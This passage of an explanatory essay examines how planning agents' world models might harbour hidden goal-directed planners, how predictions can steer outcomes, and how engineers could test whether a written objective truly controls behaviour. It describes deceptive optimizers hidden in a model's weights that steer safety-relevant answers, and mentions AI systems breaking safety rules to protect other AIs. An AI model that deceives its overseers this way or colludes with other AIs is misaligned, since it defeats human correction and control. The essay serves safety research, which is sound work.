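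The true program for the data would compete with this one, but it might be longer. It has to describe the physics of our universe and also specify which camera in it produced the data. The beings can save bits on the second part because they only reproduce data from predictors that are worth influencing. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the physics takes 500 bits in both programs, while specifying the camera takes 300 bits in the true program and only 200 in theirs. Their program would then start with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the true one.

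The argument shows that rewarding a predictor for accuracy and simplicity doesn't by itself rule out agents, though it isn't a realistic description of a robot's world model, which can't simulate a universe. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* considers a smaller version, in which a world model simulates a person who suspects he is in a simulation and tries to break out. Byrnes thinks a well-aligned agent could learn not to run detailed simulations of possible adversaries.

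A more ordinary version of this risk requires only that other AI systems exist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns about predictors that end up predicting the output of other AIs. If another company's robot has a bad goal, an accurate world model has to predict bad behavior from it. That prediction helps a planner avoid the robot, but it is more dangerous in a world action model such as DreamZero, which carries out the behavior it predicts.

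### Asking for help when models disagree

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen et al., 2021) presents a method to limit the harm a hidden agent could do. It applies to an imitator, a program that learns to act like a demonstrator. The imitator tracks every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator what to do.

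Suppose three plausible models predict what a driver will do:

| | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | 10% | 90% |
| Imitator | 10% | 10% |

The imitator asks for help the other 80% of the time. If Model C contains an agent that wants a crash, that agent can make the imitator ask for help, but it can't make the imitator drive on more often than Model A would. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and his co-authors prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability stays bounded with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help quickly become rarer.

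In LeCun's agent, the imitator could be the actor and the demonstrator could be the planner. The actor would then switch to planning whenever its plausible models disagreed. This might catch an actor that heads for the pillar, if one of the other models still heads for the table. But it wouldn't protect against a misleading world model, because the planner relies on that model.

The number of questions could also be enormous. In the comments, Christiano describes a worst case with N models, only one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, all the false models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false model's output differs from the rest. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions is then inversely proportional to the true model's prior probability, which Christiano thinks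 could be less than 1 in 2^(100 trillion).

Cohen finds this case implausible. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he would expect at least half of the false models with a higher prior than the true model to predict something else. Ordinary data should therefore eliminate false models quickly at first. Later, the outcome depends on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the true model.

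Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, sketched an algorithm that makes this comparison explicit for a choice between two predictions. Let ε be the most prior weight that all the treacherous models could have together, and δ the least that the true model could have. If the models behind one prediction outweigh those behind the other by more than ε, the treacherous ones can't have changed the result, so the program outputs that prediction. If every remaining model agrees, it does the same. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly proportional to

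log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1,000 times δ, a program's questions could come early, and it could then work mostly by itself. But Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ questions. The safety of the method depends on this ratio, and nobody knows how to measure it. For a neural network, the method may also require running many models instead of one, which could multiply the computation needed for every decision.

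### Predictions that come true because someone acts on them

A model can also start to influence the world without containing a planner. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes imagines engineers who secretly watch a model's predictions of stock prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Suppose each kind of prediction would normally be right half the time, but the purchases make predicted rises right 80% of the time. Further training on the results then favors predicting rises, and the model may eventually stop predicting falls.

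One remedy is to train only on events that have already happened, which Byrnes calls postdiction. When a language model learns to guess the next word of an old book, the word is already on the page, so no guess can change it. Another is to tell the model what people did with its predictions. It can then learn that the price rose because the engineers bought the stock. LeCun's world model already works this way, since it receives the planned action as an input. A world action model doesn't, so it is much more exposed to this problem.

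Choosing between trained models can create the same incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues studied learners that can improve their later results by changing the data they will receive. Simple learners chose between a better reward now and a better situation on the next step. The training rule counted only the immediate reward, so the learners should have ignored the next step. But when an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful learners, some of them learned to give up immediate reward to improve their own future. Moving learners between environments reduced the effect, because a learner no longer benefited from improving its environment. An engineer who keeps whichever world model performs best in a working warehouse could accidentally create a similar incentive.

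Measuring accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals whatever probability the predictor outputs, as long as it is between 25% and 75%, so every prediction in this range is correct. A predictor that output 75% whenever the marker was left of +5, and 25% whenever it was to the right, would be perfectly calibrated and would also bring the marker from 0 to +5 in about ten steps on average.

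They propose a symmetry test. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes left from right, so if the whole line is reflected, the predictions should be reflected too:

Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z)

The steering predictor fails this test. It predicts 75% at +3, so it should predict 25% at −3, but it predicts 75% there too. A predictor that always predicted 50% would pass. The test misses some steering, because a predictor that pushes the marker toward 0 from both sides also passes. Warehouses rarely have such neat symmetries, so the test would be hard to use on a robot's world model.

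### Can training produce a predictor with no goals?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, is trying to build Scientist AI, a predictor with no preferences about the effects of its predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design, which combines a world model that generates explanations of the data with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty by using several explanations at once. In June 2025, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

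Part of the plan is for the predictor to treat human goals as facts to explain, so that it doesn't pick them up from human writing. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain some of the misbehavior of current AI systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. Scientist AI would therefore train on records of who said what. If a Flat Earth Society page contains the claim that the Earth is accelerating upward, the record would show only that the claim appeared there. The predictor would separately assign a probability to the claim being true.

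The other main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that training never favors a predictor for the effects its answers would have. Training uses a fixed dataset. Engineers can record what happens after they use the predictor and add this to the data for a new training run, but they can't use it to correct the current predictor or to choose between versions of it.

Separate code would make plans and take actions. Before releasing an answer, it would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would change the odds of a specified harm. If the probability rose from 1% to 5%, the log-odds would increase by about 1.65, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. Like LeCun's design, this one uses a learned model to predict results and puts the agency in a planner that engineers can inspect.

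Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialized predictors by their scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because causing the kind of harm they consider would take many coordinated wrong answers to safety questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards predictors for their effects on the world. Both expectations are based on arguments rather than measurements of a trained predictor.

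Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", objected to Byrnes's 2021 post, and his objection also applies to C. Byrnes had argued that a search inside a predictor would usually be harmless. The search might use an imperfect standard to choose between ways of processing data, but that would only cause bad predictions until training fixed them. He saw nothing in training that would push the search to consider its effects on the outside world. Hubinger replied that training might find a deceptive planner simply because it has a short description, even if nothing rewards deception. Byrnes answered that a predictor that can't plan in the real world should be simpler still and just as accurate. Hubinger doubts this, because planning may add little complexity once a network can model the world and search through strategies. If he is right, training could greatly increase the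 share of dangerous predictors, and one mechanism could produce all the coordinated wrong answers.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer could remain hidden in the weights, giving coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They expect this to be rare, because steering would require a pattern of errors that raises the training loss. Their guarantee also leaves out the planning code that uses the predictor, so it wouldn't cover a whole agent.

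The world models in current planning agents mostly don't meet these requirements. TD-MPC2's, for example, learns partly from the critic's estimates and from data that the agent gathers while acting. A JEPA trained on a fixed set of recordings comes closer. Byrnes's answer to Skade, however, relies on the critic learning continually from the results of the agent's actions. Engineers could accommodate both by updating the critic during operation and retraining the world model separately on stored recordings. But this would be difficult in TD-MPC2, where the two train together. A robot in a new building would also have to work with an outdated world model until the next training run.

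Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe what the data processing and training must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm.

### Experiments on what predictors learn

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that looked for a planner with its own goal inside a trained world model. The Sokoban and chess studies are evidence about actors, because they found planning in networks that choose or propose moves.

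The closest work on predictors examines how they represent what they predict. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, describes experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a hidden process. The theory of optimal prediction specifies how a perfect observer would update its beliefs about that process after every symbol. Shai and his collaborators could read these beliefs from the networks' activations with a simple linear calculation, even when the possible beliefs formed a fractal. The activations also contained information about the whole future of the sequence, although the networks were trained to predict only the next symbol.

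A world model trained on short predictions might therefore learn much more about the future than its training directly requires. A hidden planner would need that kind of information, but so would a model that only predicts the movements of a worker walking to the loading door.

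## How can one test whether the written objective is in charge?

A robot that steps around a person may have scored two routes against its written objective, or its actor may have learned to step sideways there. Watching it work can't show which, because it would behave the same way in both cases. Animal psychologists had this problem with rats that press levers for food, and the test they developed in the early 1980s works for planning agents with few changes.

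### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists call the test "outcome devaluation." In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind for free. They then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When they put the lever back, rats pressed it less if they were averse to the pellets they had worked for than if they were averse to the free ones.

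Pressing the lever delivered nothing during this test. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) explains that this kept the rats from learning, as they pressed, that the lever now produced something unpleasant. The rats had to combine what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

Those rats had earned about 100 pellets in training. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, Adams next compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After 100 pellets, the aversion again reduced pressing. After 500, rats with the aversion pressed about as often as rats without it. Once the lever started delivering pellets again, rats with the aversion pressed less than the others in both groups. This showed that the aversion had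 worked in both groups, so the heavily trained rats had earlier been pressing for food they didn't want.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) report a replication in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They gave 27 mice either two or seven days of practice on the final stage of a lever task, then devalued the flavor each mouse had been earning by letting it drink as much as it liked. In the ten-minute test that followed, only the mice with two days of practice pressed less. When the team suppressed the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, mice with seven days of practice responded to devaluation again, so they had apparently kept the knowledge they needed but weren't using it.

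Perez and Dickinson compare the two kinds of control to two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that searches a model of the world and one that stores the average reward of each action. LeCun's two modes divide in much the same way, although his actor learns its habits from a planner, whereas a rat learns them from rewards.

The amount of practice doesn't reliably predict when a habit will form. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a tone was on. They still pressed less when the food was devalued, even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although other methods can produce a habit in about 360 rewarded presses. Only about half of the tones had brought food. When every tone brought food, a habit formed, and Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action once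 its reward is predictable. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats working for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. Engineers probably can't tell from the number of training examples which of an agent's skills have stopped depending on the cost, so they would have to test each one.

### Changing the cost without retraining

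To test a planning agent, engineers freeze every learned part, change one term of the written cost, and return the agent to familiar situations. They freeze the learned parts because, if the critic and the actor kept learning, the agent could come to follow the new cost by trial and error, which would only show that it can learn.

Suppose the warehouse robot steps into the side aisle in 180 of 200 trials, and the engineers then add a cost of 10 for every predicted state in that aisle. Manusky and colleagues' index can measure the effect by dividing the responses after devaluation by the total from both tests, so 0.5 means the change had no effect and 0 means the behavior stopped. If the robot still steps into the aisle 170 times, the index is 170 / 350 = 0.49. If it does so 4 times, the index is 0.02.

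An index of 0.49 doesn't show which part is responsible. One way to find out, as with the mice, is to switch off the suspected part and repeat the test. Here the engineers would make the planner search without the actor's proposals.

| Normal agent | Planner without the actor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the new cost | Follows it | The written cost determines this choice |
| Ignores it | Follows it | The actor determines the choice |
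| Ignores it | Ignores it | The critic or world model is at fault, or the change was too small |
| Follows it | Ignores it | The planner can't find good plans without the actor |

If the change to the written objective is too small, a sound planner will keep the same plan and appear to be acting from habit. The detour through the side aisle costs 6 and waiting costs 8. The detour includes three states in the side aisle, so adding 0.5 to the cost of each raises its total to 7.5, and it is still the right choice.

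Research on people has had a similar problem. In several studies, participants ate one snack until they were full and then kept pressing a key to earn more of it, which looked like a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of them still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They had 107 students work for money instead, then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habit than one day. The students who kept pressing tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked badly, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The team found the same pattern when they reanalyzed data from two of the snack studies. Engineers can avoid this mistake by first checking, with a slow and thorough search in a trusted simulator, that the new cost really changes the best plan.

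The test can also make an agent look better than it is. An actor that takes the destination as an input would pass a test that only changed the destination. A planner that looks five steps ahead will account for an added cost within those steps, but its frozen critic will still estimate everything later under the old rules. The engineers should therefore change several kinds of cost, including some that fall beyond the planner's horizon.

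Manusky and colleagues also changed what the lever did. Food now arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. The mice with more practice pressed more, so they earned less food. Engineers could test the robot in a similar way by blocking the far end of the side aisle and retraining only the world model, leaving the cost unchanged. If the agent keeps entering the aisle, it isn't using its own predictions.

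### Comparing the actor with the planner

A more direct test is to give the actor and the planner the same state and compare what they do. Random states are a poor choice. In the first warehouse, the packing table stood away from the orange pillar in only 2 of 1,000 episodes, so an engineer who samples 300 episodes has a 55% chance of seeing none of these cases. It is better to construct unusual states by moving landmarks, blocking aisles or changing where people stand, much as the adversary in minimax-regret training does.

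The difference between the two actions can be misleading, because passing a person on the left or on the right may cost the same. A more useful measure is the difference in cost:

gap = cost of the actor's route − cost of the planner's route

The engineers should calculate the planner's cost and the actor's cost in a simulator they trust. Suppose the table is 20 steps away, each step before delivery adds 1 to the cost, and a trial ends after 100 steps. The planner delivers the parcel at a cost of 20. The actor stands at the pillar until the trial ends, at a cost of 100, so the gap is 80.

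A large gap could mean a wrong goal or a lack of skill. To tell them apart, the engineers can borrow an idea from the agents-and-devices test and check whether the robot reaches the pillar from many starting points. A negative gap means the planner is the weaker of the two, as LeWorldModel's planner was at moving cubes.

A small gap is reassuring only if the planner is independent of the actor. If the actor supplies the planner's candidates, or both rely on a critic that favors the pillar, they may agree on the wrong destination.

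### Giving the planner more search and a longer view

Engineers can also increase the search budget and see whether the agent's choices change. If the robot heads for the pillar with 10 simulations but for the table with 800, the actor was probably making the decision at the smaller budget.

If the choices stay the same, the planner may have been right from the start, or it may never have tried the better plan. The engineers can find out by putting the route to the table on the planner's list of candidates themselves. If the planner now picks it, the search had failed to find it. If the planner rejects it, the fault is in the scoring, which means the world model, the weights or the critic.

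A changed choice isn't always an improvement, since more search gives the planner more chances to find a plan whose cost the critic underestimates. The engineers should run the old and new choices in the simulator to see which has the lower cost.

One can test the critic by replacing its estimate with a long simulation that adds up only the intrinsic cost. In the second warehouse, with the critic's estimate, the route to the table appeared to cost 30 and the route to the pillar 20. Over a 100-step simulation, the table route costs 20 and the pillar route 100. If the planner switches from the pillar to the table when given these totals, the critic's estimate had determined its original choice.

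The simulation needs actions for all the steps after the planned ones. If this actor supplied them, it would turn around after five steps toward the table and go to the pillar. Both plans would then have a cost of 100, and the test would be uninformative. In a warehouse, a shortest-path algorithm could supply the later actions from a map instead. A robot arm folding laundry has no such map, so the test is much harder to run there.

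World-model errors also build up over a long simulation. If the model has a 1% chance of losing track of the parcel at each step, it has only a 37% chance of still tracking it after 100 steps. If a simulator with hand-written physics exists, using it avoids this problem.

### Reading the plan and changing it

A plan governs an agent's behavior only if the agent follows it, so one can check whether the plan predicts what the agent will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) did this for four agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA is a reactive agent.

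For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The network for MuZero was correct 40% of the time when given the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

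They also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The explicit plans improved these predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't, probably because the blue square had no effect on the reward, so the agents could ignore it.

Another way to predict what an agent will do is to run a copy of it in a learned world model and watch. For DRC and IMPALA, this worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, but the world model was very accurate. Chung and colleagues then made accurate modeling harder by shrinking the model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the character up to one step from its true position. Predictions of actions generally became worse with simulations than with explicit plans. A planner can still follow a plan based on bad predictions, whereas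 a simulated agent sees strange states and may behave in ways it never would in the real game. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

Engineers could use such forecasts to stop an agent before it does something dangerous, although Chung and colleagues warn of false alarms. But a plan that predicts behavior may still have come from the actor. If the actor gives the pillar a 99% prior and there are only 10 simulations, a search like MuZero's would mostly explore the walk to the pillar. The resulting plan would accurately predict where the robot goes, but the written cost would have had almost no effect on the choice of plan.

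Changing the plan is a stronger test than reading it. The Sokoban experiments did this by editing activations, but it is easier with an explicit planner, because engineers can swap the chosen plan for another just before the robot acts. If the robot carries on as before, something other than the plan is controlling it. To test the cost function as well, they can insert a person into the world model's predictions, on the planned path, without changing the camera image. The robot will take another route if it is controlled by a planner that uses the penalty for contact, but not if it is controlled by an actor that only gets the camera image. The engineers should also insert a person far from the path, because an edit can disturb an agent just by being unusual.

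### Checking the actor's proposals before it acts

If these tests show that the actor makes many of the decisions, the designers can add a step in which the world model predicts the result of each proposal and the cost function scores it. The robot acts only if the score is below a limit. This check takes little computation, because a five-step proposal needs only five runs of the world model, compared with 45,000 for one of LeWorldModel's searches.

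The check is much better at catching collisions than wrong destinations. Five steps toward either the pillar or the table have a cost of 5, so the agent would need a longer prediction, a good critic or a search over alternatives to discover that the table is better. Any of these would take up much of the time it saved by using the actor.

The check can also approve a collision. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second toward a person, and the actor proposes to start braking 1.5 metres away. The world model learned from lightly loaded robots, which slow down by 2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

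speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 4 / 4 = 1 metre

so the model predicts that the robot will stop half a metre short of the person. The predicted cost is 2 for the time taken and 0 for contact. The limit is 10, so the robot goes ahead. But today it is carrying a heavy load and slows down half as quickly, so it needs 2 metres to stop. It hits the person at 1 metre per second, and the true cost is 52.

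A full search would have used the same world model and could have made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model safety that a model-based evaluation is more useful when the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates. Here, a hand-written rule could assume the weakest braking the robot might ever have, say 0.8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance would then be 2.5 metres, and the rule would reject the proposal. However, the rule would also make an empty robot slow to about 1.5 metres per second at this distance, although it could safely travel at 2.

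### Other designs and what they cost

An agent could use its actor in familiar situations and return to search in unfamiliar ones. It could switch to search when several actors disagree, much as Cohen's method uses disagreement to decide when to ask for help. Even rare searches would slow the agent down, though. If the actor takes 0.01 seconds and a search takes 5 seconds, sending 5% of decisions to the planner raises the average decision time to about 0.26 seconds. The robot also needs something safe to do while it searches, and standing still isn't always safe. The agent could easily fail to switch in the second warehouse, where the pillar, the table and the shelves all look familiar and only their arrangement is new.

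Designers could instead retrain the actor every time they change the cost. If a search takes 5 seconds, producing new plans for 100,000 stored states takes almost six days on one machine. The designers could save much of this time by storing the predicted states of several good plans for each example, not just the winning action. If they then raise the cost of the side aisle, they can recalculate the cost of each stored plan without a new search. The detour now costs 36 and waiting costs 8, so waiting becomes the correct action. This works only if the best plan under the new cost is among those stored. Retraining also wouldn't remove a proxy goal that fits both the old and new examples.

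*Dual policy as self-model for planning* (Yoo, de la Torre and Yang, 2023) separates the network that acts from the network that proposes actions to the planner. In the paper's simulated task, an agent has to reach a goal without meeting a predator. With separate networks, it succeeded in 86.9% of episodes, compared with 85.6% when one network did both jobs and 65.8% without planning. The separation made training more stable but required training another network. It probably wouldn't make the planner independent of the actor's past behavior, because the proposing network learns by imitating the agent's past actions. If the agent usually went to the pillar, both networks would propose going there.

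Finally, designers can block the cost's training signal from reaching the world model. This protects the model's predictions from the critic's mistakes and should make them more useful when the cost changes. But the model no longer gets any indication of which details matter, so it may predict the pattern on the floor very well and miss a small obstacle.

As a compromise, Chung and colleagues still trained their world models to predict values, but added a loss that penalized any difference between the predicted image and the real one, to make the models represent things that don't affect the reward. This didn't reduce the agents' performance. But when the researchers shrank the model, an example of its predictions showed the blue square disappearing and a box going through a wall.
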